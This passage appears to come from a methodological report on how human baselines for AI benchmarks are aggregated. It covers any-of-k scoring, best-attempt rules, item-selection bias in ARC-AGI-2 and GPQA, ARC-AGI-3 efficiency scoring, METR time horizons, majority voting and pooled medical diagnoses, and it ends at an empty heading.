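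Three people with one try each would probably solve many more puzzles between them than one person with three tries, about 81% compared with 64%. On an average puzzle, 52.2% of people failed the first try. If all puzzles were equally hard, all three people would fail 0.522³, or 14.2%, of the time. But some puzzles are harder than others, which makes shared failures more common. The solve rates had a standard deviation of 23 points, or about 18 after removing the noise from testing only ten people per puzzle. This variation adds roughly 3 × 0.522 × 0.18², or 5 points, to the failure rate, bringing it to about 19%. The estimate assumes that solve rates are spread fairly evenly around their average.

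Suppose half of all people know the trick behind a puzzle and always solve it, and the other half never do. One random person has a 50% chance of solving it, no matter how many tries they get. Three random people have an 87.5% chance of including at least one who knows the trick.

Let r be a person's chance of solving an item on a single try, which varies between people and averages p. If each person's tries are independent given r, one randomly chosen person with k tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − E[(1 − r)^k], where E is the average over people. If k different randomly chosen people get one try each, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The second probability is always at least as high as the first, and for k ≥ 2 they are equal only when everyone has the same r.

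Psychologists have measured a similar effect with numerical guesses. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students at the University of Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events, and then to guess again. Averaging two guesses helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If an event took place in 1800, guesses of 1760 and 1820 are off by an average of 30 years, but they average to 1790, which is only 10 years off. Guesses of 1820 and 1840 are also off by an average of 30 years, but they average to 1830, which is still 30 years off.

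About half of the students just made a second guess. The researchers asked the others to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new guess. The researchers also paired each first guess from this second group with other people's first guesses.

| First guess averaged with | Accuracy gain, percentage points | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
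|---|---|---|
| The same person's second guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

Another person's guess was therefore much more useful than a simple repeat. The value of the special instructions is less certain. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a comment on the study, argues that their advantage disappears when the measure of accuracy doesn't depend on how often people give the same answer twice. The dispute doesn't extend to averaging itself. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight studies, including the 2009 one, as evidence that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy.

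Time between guesses may also help. Vul and Pashler, in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), found a larger gain from averaging when people waited before guessing again. They argued that the delay made the second guess less dependent on the first. The effect didn't appear in a later replication, but it did appear in much larger data sets.

Those data sets come from a Dutch casino chain that invited visitors to guess the number of objects in a large container, with a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses from three yearly competitions. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when both were made at the same time, and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess, so other differences between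 them might explain part of this result.

The average of ten guesses from one person was only as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.6 to 2.0 different people. Going from ten guesses to an unlimited number would have added almost no accuracy.

To explain this limit, van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in a guess into a bias that everyone shares, a bias particular to the person (with variance τ²), and random noise that changes from guess to guess (with variance σ²). Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces the personal biases. Leaving aside the shared bias, the average of unlimited guesses from one person has an expected squared error of τ², and the average of single guesses from T people has an expected squared error of (τ² + σ²)/T. These are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ². After the researchers removed the effect of learning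 over time, T was about 1.5, which means that the variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise.

These experiments average numbers, whereas any-of-k needs only one success, so their figures don't carry over directly to test scores. But in both cases, repeated tries by one person help less than tries by different people, because someone who lacks a piece of knowledge usually still lacks it on the next try, while another person may have it. A human any-of-eight score and a model's pass@8 therefore measure different things even with the same number of attempts, since the first draws on eight people's knowledge and the second samples one trained model eight times.

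### The best attempt and the average attempt

Some human baselines keep only the best attempt at each task, as in *AppSci-Bench*. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used this rule for people but not for AI. In this test, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Graders break each paper down into detailed requirements, and a submission's score is the weighted share it meets.

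For the human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. It collected three attempts at each of four papers and used the best of the three as an "expert" score. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 model averaged 26.6% over three runs, so this compares the best of three human attempts with an average AI attempt.

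The published results don't show how much this matters. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The 15-point human lead would disappear if the scores of human attempts at the same paper had a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is possible for projects this long and difficult. The rule also affects the finding that people overtook o1 after about 24 hours, since an average human attempt would have taken longer to catch up, or might never have caught up.

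The study has no 48-hour average for people, because only the leading attempt on each paper continued after the first week. But Starace and colleagues evaluated all the attempts at one week, so they could compare an average human attempt with an average o1 run at that point. Participants could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so the baseline isn't purely human.

A best-of-three score is realistic for a laboratory that can pay for three attempts and recognise the best one. Recognising it can be slow here, since Starace and colleagues found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. They used a language model as the grader for that reason.

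Selecting the best individual raises a different problem, because the top scorer in a group is often lucky as well as skilled. In the FrontierMath competition, team scores ranged from about 13% to 26%. The average team solved about 55% of the eight problems that anyone solved. If all eight teams had been equally good, the top score would still have been about 28% through luck alone. The winning team's 26% is therefore no evidence that it was better than the others, and using it as the baseline would put people ahead of o4-mini's 22% without good reason.

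When each person attempts only a few items, the best individual score can be meaningless. On the ARC evaluation set, around 320 participants share the best score of 100%, and most of them were scored on five puzzles or fewer. Researchers can reduce the role of luck by choosing the best person on one set of items and measuring that person's score on another. They also need to give each person enough items for the first score to be informative.

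### When the rule doesn't change the verdict

Sometimes the gap is so large that the choice between average and best makes no difference. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts. The 12 licensed accountants Mercor hired, who had an average of five and a half years' experience, completed four tasks based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. The tasks involved finding the right numbers in the company's files, doing the calculations and producing a table of results.

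The accountants averaged about 37%, and their best attempt scored about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on each of its 20 attempts. It finished each in under ten minutes, while most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

The model's average, best and worst attempts all received the maximum score of 100%, so no aggregation rule could put the accountants ahead. Even if Mercor gave the group credit for every requirement that at least one of the 12 accountants met, the group could only tie.

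The rule would have mattered for earlier models on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 69%, well above the average accountant but below the best human attempt. Someone could have used these results to argue either that AI was already better than accountants or that it was still far behind them.

The study is weaker evidence about accounting as a whole. Mercor sells the kind of expert-made tasks that the study used, so it has a commercial interest in them, although Barton is open about their limits. The experts who wrote the tasks originally designed them to make AI models fail, and added traps that compound, so one overlooked number can ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Participants had no colleagues to ask and no experience with the company. The tasks also left out work such as talking to clients, and Barton says the results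 don't show that AI can replace accountants.

Mercor also simplified the tasks for the study. On the full 100-task benchmark, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a highest AI score of 71.5%. That leaves enough room for accountants to score higher that the result could again depend on whether the model is compared with an average accountant, the best accountant or a pool of accountants.

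## Baselines built only from successes

An any-of-k score counts an item as a human failure only if everybody failed it. Some baselines drop those failures too. A developer can remove the items that too few people solved and report how people did on the rest, or measure the time and effort of only the people who finished. Both methods make people look more capable than they would if every attempt counted.

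### How ARC-AGI-2 came to list people at 100%

ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid puzzles as the original ARC, but they are harder. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2026) tested it on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for every task solved. A task has one or more test pairs, each consisting of a grid to complete and its solution. About two-thirds of the tasks had only one pair.

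The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs and got 8,277 right, or 62%. Any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after ten seconds counted as a failure. Participants had some reason to skip hard puzzles, because they could spend the time on easier ones that paid the same $5.

A task qualified for ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people solved at least one of its test pairs within two tries. More than 300 tasks did not qualify, according to an outside count from a chart in the paper. ARC Prize has suggested that these excluded tasks could become a harder test, "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme". The foundation's leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100% on the tasks that remained.

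The 100% for ARC-AGI-2, like the one for ARC-AGI-3, restates the condition for including a task in the test, and nobody actually scored it. The leaderboard's 98% for the original ARC, by contrast, is the higher score of the two people who tried the private tasks; the other got 97%. A reader comparing the two figures could easily conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is a little easier for people, although its designers meant it to be harder and say that every task takes deliberate thought.

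### What each average covers

At least five figures for the average person on ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation.

| Figure | What it averages |
|---|---|
| 62% | All attempts at all test pairs, including pairs that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 66% | Attempts at test pairs pooled together, so a pair with more attempts counts for more |
| 75% | The success rate on each task, with every task counting equally |
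| 60% | An average on ARC Prize's website, which doesn't make clear which tasks it covers |
| About 53% | An outside estimate for the semi-private set, the 120 tasks that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models |

Chollet and colleagues report the 66% and the 75% together in a passage about the final tasks. The increase from 62% to 66% therefore probably comes from dropping the tasks that people failed, although the paper doesn't make fully clear which attempts the 66% includes.

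The 75% average is a poor measure of how well people do on the tasks used to score AI systems. ARC Prize put the tasks that most people solved easily into a public training set, which is much larger than the sets it uses for scoring. If every task counts equally, the easy ones dominate the average.

The 53% estimate uses a chart that shows about 4.8 successful people per semi-private task. ARC Prize said in its launch announcement that nine or ten people tried each task on average, and 4.8 out of nine is 53%. But the totals in the paper come to only 7.3 attempts per test pair, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%. The lower estimate is right only if tasks in the semi-private set had more testers than the rest. ARC Prize has released the testing data, so readers could check which estimate is right.

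These differences can change whether AI or humans score higher. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public evaluation tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this "well beyond human level performance". That description is fair if people score 60%, but the result only ties the per-task average of 75% and is 25 points below the human panel's 100%.

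### The case for requiring two solvers

ARC Prize wants to test for things people can do and AI can't, so it needs proof that every task is solvable. If a puzzle had a broken example or a rule no one could infer, we would learn nothing about an AI system from its failure. The original ARC's makers never ran a large human study under consistent conditions. For each ARC-AGI-2 task, ARC Prize can point to two members of the public who solved it without training.

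The number of other puzzles the developers discarded doesn't weaken this argument. Solvers are unlikely to have found the right answer by luck, since an answer can be a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Requiring two solvers also gives some protection against puzzles with several reasonable answers, where one person might happen to pick the intended one.

Under the entry rule, a person who solved only one of a task's two test pairs counted towards the threshold, so a task could pass without anyone completing it. Chollet and colleagues report a further check that rules this out for the three evaluation sets, because two outside testers completed every task in them.

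Proof of solvability doesn't require many people to succeed, however, and "easy for humans" does. ARC Prize uses both descriptions.

### Why the same people can't select and score

Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain task, and a task enters the test if at least two of nine random testers solve it. The chance that this task enters is 1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 26%. If it does, the testers' success rate on it will be at least 22%, double the true rate of 11%.

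The table gives the same calculation for other tasks, again with nine testers.

| True solve rate | Chance of passing | Testers' average solve rate when the task passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 11% | 26% | 26% |
| 30% | 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 80% |

The distortion is large for hard tasks and vanishes for easy ones, so its effect on a whole test depends on how many hard candidates the developers started with. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate tasks, half with a solve rate of one in nine and half with a solve rate of two in three. The average person would solve 39% of them. About 132 of the hard tasks and nearly all of the easy ones pass. The average person would solve 55% of this smaller set, but the testers' own results on it average 58%.

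Most of the rise from 39% to 58% is real, because the remaining tasks are easier. Only the last three points come from luck. Luck inflates the at-least-two score more. That score is 100% for the original testers by construction, but if nine new people took the same test, only about 85% of the tasks would be solved by at least two of them. Around three-quarters of the hard tasks that qualified the first time would not qualify again.

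The ARC-AGI-2 rule was also much stricter for some tasks than for others, because the number of people who tried each task ranged from two to ten. With two testers, both have to succeed, so a task that one person in nine can solve passes about 1% of the time. With ten testers, the same task passes 31% of the time.

Chollet and colleagues used the same results to balance the evaluation sets, whose average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point. There are too few data to show that the sets match this closely. With 120 tasks per set and seven to ten people per task, chance alone would produce an average gap of one to two points between two equally hard sets, so a new group of people would probably find a larger gap.

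The remedy is to select the items with one group of people and measure the baseline with another. The second group's results don't affect which items are selected, so their luck is as likely to be bad as good. This requires a second round of testing, but only on the items selected in the first.

Another correction needs no new data. It counts a person's result on an item only if at least two other people solved that item, so no one's own success helps select the items they are scored on. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 environments, this lowers the average solve rate from 45% to about 44%, so lucky testers explain little of the human average there. The correction can't account for the public games being easier than the private ones.

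### GPQA Diamond

Researchers can also select questions because some people got them wrong. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Its most widely used part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. The researchers kept a question if two experts in the field answered it correctly and most of the three non-experts got it wrong. They made some allowance for experts who missed a question and then recognised their mistake. The non-experts were skilled in other fields and could search the web.

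The filter raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts'. The non-experts got about 22% of the Diamond questions right, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The filter would also lower the score of three people who guessed every answer, from 25% on all the questions to 17% on those that at most one of them answered correctly.

The experts who checked the questions scored about 81% on the Diamond set. In 2024 OpenAI recruited other experts with PhDs, who had no part in choosing the questions, and they scored about 70%. The two groups may also have differed in skill or effort, so the selection of questions may not explain the whole gap. But a model that scored 75% would be below the first expert baseline and above the second.

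### Revising a game until two people finish it

ARC-AGI-3 also requires two solvers, but they must finish the whole environment. If fewer than two of the ten testers do, the environment goes back to its developer, who looks at where players dropped out, watches recordings of their play and revises the game. The foundation tested 414 candidates this way, with 2,893 attempts by 486 people, to arrive at the final 135.

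Revising a game can make it more solvable by removing an unclear rule or a sudden jump in difficulty, but it also gives the game another chance to pass by luck. If revisions made no difference and one person in nine could finish the game, it would pass 31% of the time with one group of ten, 52% with two groups and 67% with three. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't report how many rounds of testing each game needed.

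The foundation also left out the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort, often giving up on hard ones to try more of the easy ones. It attributes their behavior to a misunderstanding of the pay, which was again a fixed fee plus $5 per success. Excluding these sessions is reasonable for a study of what people can do, but it removes failures from the human record. A developer who runs an AI system on the same games can't discard the runs in which the system gave up early.

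### Counting the actions of those who finished

The official ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as on finishing. It compares the number of actions an AI system takes on a level with a human baseline for that level. In *ARC-AGI-3* the formula for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. If h is 10, a system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

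The environment score is a weighted average in which each level's weight equals its number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first four gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the upper-median player (third out of four, or third out of five). The ranking leaves out people who never completed the level. An AI system gets a zero when it fails, and the foundation stops the system's run once it has used five times the human median number of actions.

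The scoring gives the most weight to the levels with the fewest and strongest human players. On bp35, which only two players finished, the slower of the two sets the baseline for the last level. In 15 of the 25 public environments, the median player among everyone who tried did not complete the last level. In these environments, an AI system that completed the last level in twice as many actions as the baseline would outdo most people but receive only 25% for the level.

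The baseline therefore describes a typical finisher, and the average player falls well short of it. On the environment ar25, five of ten players completed all eight levels. Because the other five did not, the ten players could average at most 74%, before any deduction for extra actions.

ARC Prize made the baseline more lenient in April 2026. Until then, h was the action count of the second-best player on the level. ARC Prize said it made the change because of luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and those who guessed wrong could not match the lowest action counts however well they played afterwards. If five finishers took 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 actions, the change raises the baseline from 50 to 60, and the score of an AI system that takes 100 actions rises from 25% to 36%.

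The foundation also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level ended up below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level. Together, the two changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of people and AI systems. The effect on AI scores was small partly because the best model at the time scored only 0.5%.

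The published descriptions of the new cap are inconsistent. The formula in the paper limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132%. In the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation, the maximum is 115%. The difference affects how much strong levels can make up for a weak one. Suppose an AI system reaches the cap on each of the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if it uses 68% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the formula, but only 20% more under the 115% maximum.

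Critics object that ARC Prize treats the baseline as 100% human performance without saying how the average person would score. The figures for ar25 support this objection. Critics also say that squaring pushes the score of any system clearly less efficient than people towards zero, which makes it a poor measure of early progress. ARC Prize replies that giving half credit for twice as many actions would blur the difference between near-human and wasteful play. A developer who wants to track slow improvement can look instead at the share of levels completed.

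Another complaint is that the caps hide performance above the human level, because no environment score can go above 100%. This made no practical difference in early 2026, when models scored below 1%, but it matters more now that GPT-6 Astra beats the median tested person on nearly every level. If that median is the scoring baseline, it leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the model's lead over the typical player is larger than the comparison suggests.

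### How long a task takes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses successful human attempts to measure how long tasks are. Its best-known result is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated it with the formula

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

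For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is less affected by very long times than an ordinary average is. The largest group was 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Kwa and colleagues used 286 of about 460 human attempts at these tasks, after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

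Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose five people would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task, a geometric mean of 4 hours, but anyone still working stops after 5 hours. Only the three fastest succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 2 hours. A model that completes this task half the time then appears to have a horizon of 2 hours instead of 4, so the success filter here understates the AI's ability relative to people.

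*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A crude calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. People made 460 attempts for 286 usable successes, or 1.6 attempts per success. If failures took as long as successes, people would spend 61% more time per success than a successful attempt takes.

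There is no single correct way to count a failure. Someone who runs out of time on a task might have finished an hour later, or never. Others give up before time runs out. On ARC-AGI-3, where players could continue for at least 20 minutes, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1. The length of a failed attempt shows only that the person hadn't solved the game by then.

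METR has put little weight on its participants' success rates because, it says, participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using those rates anyway. A fixed 50% target requires a model to be equally reliable on short and long tasks, although people become less reliable as tasks get longer. Comparing the model's success rate with people's at each length would count failures on both sides. But if most of the human failures on long tasks come from boredom or poor pay, the comparison would show AI catching up with people who weren't trying hard. Offering people better incentives on the long tasks would show whether this is the case.

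The choice has little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the trend. The public data are not enough to test this.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, an increase of 28% to 47% equals one or two months of progress, which someone who wants to know when models will reach a certain horizon can almost ignore.

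Who attempts the tasks matters far more. Kwa and colleagues gave a few problems from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At the current pace of AI progress, that range corresponds to 8 to 15 months. METR attributes the gap to the contractors' lack of context. For the same reason, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need. This error is in the opposite direction to the one caused by leaving out failed attempts.

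The 2025 time horizons also combine several aggregation rules. For RE-Bench, a group of machine learning research tasks, METR set the task length at eight hours and counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Weak human attempts lowered the score a model needed on RE-Bench, but METR excluded such attempts on HCAST. For 21 HCAST tasks without a usable human success, METR estimated the length itself.

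Removing those estimates had little effect in 2025, probably because models failed nearly all of the tasks they covered. The estimates matter more now that Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update still rates difficulty by how long human testers take to finish, but it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

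Measuring human completion times directly is expensive for long tasks. Two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, plus the time spent on failed attempts. Estimating the times avoids that work, but the estimates may still reflect only successes, because a person asked how long a task takes will usually imagine somebody finishing it.

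## Majority vote among people who do not talk

Under majority vote, a group gets an item wrong if most members agree on a wrong answer, even if one member solves it. A majority baseline can therefore fall below the individual mean, which an any-of-k baseline never does. Whether the majority baseline is above or below that mean depends on how many people get each item right and whether those who get it wrong give the same wrong answer.

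### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on an item with two possible answers. Each of them is right with probability p, and their votes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over every j above n/2

If p is more than one half, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 100%. If p is less than one half, it falls towards zero. At exactly one half, a panel of any size does as well as one person.

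| People voting | Solve rate 60% | Solve rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

Adding two people to a panel of n = 2m + 1 can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both newcomers choose the other one. This corrects a wrong result if both newcomers are right and overturns a right result if both are wrong. The net change in the panel's accuracy is C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Going from three voters to five at a solve rate of 60% adds 3 × 0.24² × 0.2, or about 3.5 percentage points.

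The theorem assumes that votes are independent. People with the same training or the same source of information often make the same mistakes, and then a majority vote improves accuracy less than the table suggests.

It also applies to one item at a time, so p is an item's solve rate, not the average score on a test. As a panel grows, its score on a test of two-option items approaches the share of items that more than half of people get right. Three tests on which the average person scores 60% can therefore have quite different majority baselines.

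| Solve rates on the test | Individual mean | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every item | 60% | 75% |
| 80% on two-thirds of the items, 20% on the rest | 60% | 66% |
| 100% on a third of the items, 40% on the rest | 60% | 50% |

An AI system that scores 62% beats the average person on all three tests but beats the majority only on the last one.

Majority voting has a much larger effect on the score when the share of people who solve an item is on the same side of 50% for most items. If 70% of people solve each item, a majority vote of eleven people scores 92%. If 30% do, it scores 8%, although at least one of the eleven would solve a given item 98% of the time.

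### More than two answers

The 8% figure applies when everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, as they must when there are only two options. With more options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common. The next table keeps the solve rate at 30% and varies the answers of the other 70%. Ties are broken at random.

| People voting | All wrong answers alike | Wrong answers spread evenly over seven options | No two wrong answers alike |
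|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 54% |
| 11 | 8% | 60% | 90% |

The last column approximates the results on a puzzle with millions of possible answers, provided that people's mistakes have no common cause. Two people who agree are then almost certainly right, so majority vote works much like the at-least-two rule. The majority baseline on a hard test can therefore be far below or far above the average person's score, and researchers can't tell which from the solve rates without also looking at the wrong answers.

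Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved how quickly such a vote settles on an answer. Their subject is repeated samples from a language model, but the mathematics is the same for people who answer independently. Let p₁ be the share of people who give the right answer, p_k the share who give wrong answer k, and N the number of voters. If the right answer is the most common one in the population, the vote is right with a probability of at least

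1 − Σ e^(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²), summed over the wrong answers

If some wrong answer k is more common than the right one, the vote is right with a probability of at most

e^(−N(√p_k − √p₁)²)

The square roots come from comparing the right answer with one wrong answer, k. Each voter adds one to k's lead with probability p_k, subtracts one with probability p₁, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For any z above 1, the chance that k ties or beats the right answer is at most the average of z raised to the power of k's lead, which is (1 − p₁ − p_k + p_k z + p₁/z)^N. This is smallest at z = √(p₁/p_k), where the bracket equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p_k)². Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), the chance is at most e^(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²), which is the term for k in the sum.

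In the example with seven wrong options, the formula guarantees that a vote of 100 people is right at least 97% of the time. For eleven people, its lower bound is below zero and so guarantees nothing, while the exact figure is 60%. The theorem is therefore informative about large crowds but not about the panels of three to ten people used for most human baselines. It is more useful as a warning that voting can reinforce a common mistake. If 30% of people give the right answer and 45% share one mistake, a vote of 100 people is right at most 22% of the time, and a vote of 300 at most about 1%.

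### The average viewer and the consensus

*HumanVQA* has the data to compare the two baselines on the same answers. Kang and colleagues tested 153 people on 960 questions about images, from ten existing benchmarks. The main results come from 100 online participants who chose between two answers to each question. The average person's accuracy depended on how long the image stayed on the screen and whether the question came before it.

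| Viewing condition | Average person | Models above the average person (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% | 13 |
| Question, then image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% | 13 |
| Image for as long as the person wants, then the question | 75.8% | 7 |
| Question, then image for as long as the person wants | 81.0% | 6 |

For each question and condition, Kang and colleagues also define a human consensus, the answer that most participants gave. Four to nine people answered each question in each condition. The researchers use the consensus to study which questions people and models miss. They don't report its accuracy, but for the best viewing condition it can be worked out from their other figures.

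Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash was right on 93.5% of the questions, or about 898. It missed 28 that the consensus got right and correctly answered between 32 and 71 that the consensus missed, so the consensus was right on at least 855. The same calculation for the weakest model, which was right on about 550, gives a maximum of 871 for the consensus. The consensus was therefore right on 89% to 91% of the questions, about nine points above the average person.

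Six of the 20 models beat the average person in this condition, but only Gemini-3.8-Flash beats the consensus. The number that beat the consensus depends on how ties are scored. Kang and colleagues count a tied vote as correct, and 34 questions ended in a tie. Counting ties as wrong would lower the consensus score by 3.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both at about 88%, would then beat it too, and GPT-4.1 at 87.0% would be too close to call. Panels with an odd number of people would prevent ties on two-option questions.

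Using the consensus instead of the average person as the baseline changes the number of models that outperform people about as much as changing the viewing condition does. By a rough calculation from the published disagreement figures for one model, the consensus after an 80-millisecond glimpse scores 75% to 80%. Six or seven models beat that, compared with 13 that beat the average person after the same glimpse. Giving the average person the question first and unlimited time also cuts the number from 13 to six. Depending on the human baseline, one could truthfully report that 13 of these 20 models, or only one, outperformed people.

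If all the questions had been equally hard, a vote of six people who are each right 81% of the time would have scored about 99%. The actual consensus fell short because most people were wrong on roughly a tenth of the questions. Many of these involve small details in large pictures. On V\*, a benchmark of this type, the average person scored only 60.6% even in the best condition, and 48% after a glimpse, the same as guessing. Adding voters doesn't help when people can't see the detail. Kang and colleagues suggest letting people zoom in, which might raise the human score on these questions more than any aggregation rule could.

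### Pooled diagnoses

Medicine has a longer record of combining answers from people who never meet. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, pooled readings of lower-back X-rays and MRI scans were more accurate than the average reader at finding disease and at ruling it out. They were more accurate than the best reader only when the readers were about equally accurate. In *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments*, Kurvers and colleagues (2016) had reached the same conclusion about images of breast and skin cancer.

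A small example shows why similar skill matters. If three readers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If one reader is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the average is still 70% and the majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, but the group would do better to let its best member decide.

A weighted vote can fix this, but researchers first have to measure each reader's accuracy on other cases. For independent readers and two equally likely answers, the best weight for a reader with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)). The strong reader's weight is more than twice the combined weight of the two weaker readers, so the vote always follows the strong reader.

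Most diagnoses involve more than two possible answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students list the diagnoses they consider likely. The study combined several independent lists into one weighted list. Combining even two lists was significantly more accurate than using one physician's, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine, the largest tested. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' field.

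An ordinary vote couldn't have produced the gain for two people. If two voters are each right with probability p and toss a coin when they disagree, their joint answer is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. Ranked lists contain more information than votes. Suppose a first choice earns one point and a second choice half a point. If one doctor lists heart failure and then pneumonia, and another lists asthma and then heart failure, heart failure wins with 1.5 points, whereas a vote on first choices would be tied.

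If a group's list of diagnoses counts as correct when the right one appears anywhere among its top few entries, part of the gain comes from giving the group several chances, as in any-of-k. A fair comparison would let the AI system submit a list of the same length.

Someone also has to decide when two diagnoses are the same. If "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are counted separately, their votes are split, and a diagnosis that fewer people gave may win. Barnett and colleagues had human experts judge whether a diagnosis matched the correct one. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises this step as slow and open to disagreement between experts, and develops an automatic method for pooling open-ended diagnoses. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*,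 extended the evidence to family doctors by simulating groups from diagnoses they had made alone.

These results weaken any claim that an AI system outperforms "physicians" when the baseline is one physician at a time. In the 2025 study of MAI-DxO, the average physician solved 20% of the cases. A vote could do better even though most physicians were wrong, because a difficult case has many possible wrong diagnoses, which could split the wrong votes. But journals often choose difficult cases because they resemble a different condition, and if most physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis, a vote would do worse. The physicians' individual answers would show whether a vote does better or worse.

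In *Human-AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared groups of physicians, groups of language models and mixed groups, and found that the mixed groups did best. Their design compares pooled physicians with pooled models, unlike a comparison between one doctor and one system.

### The median forecast

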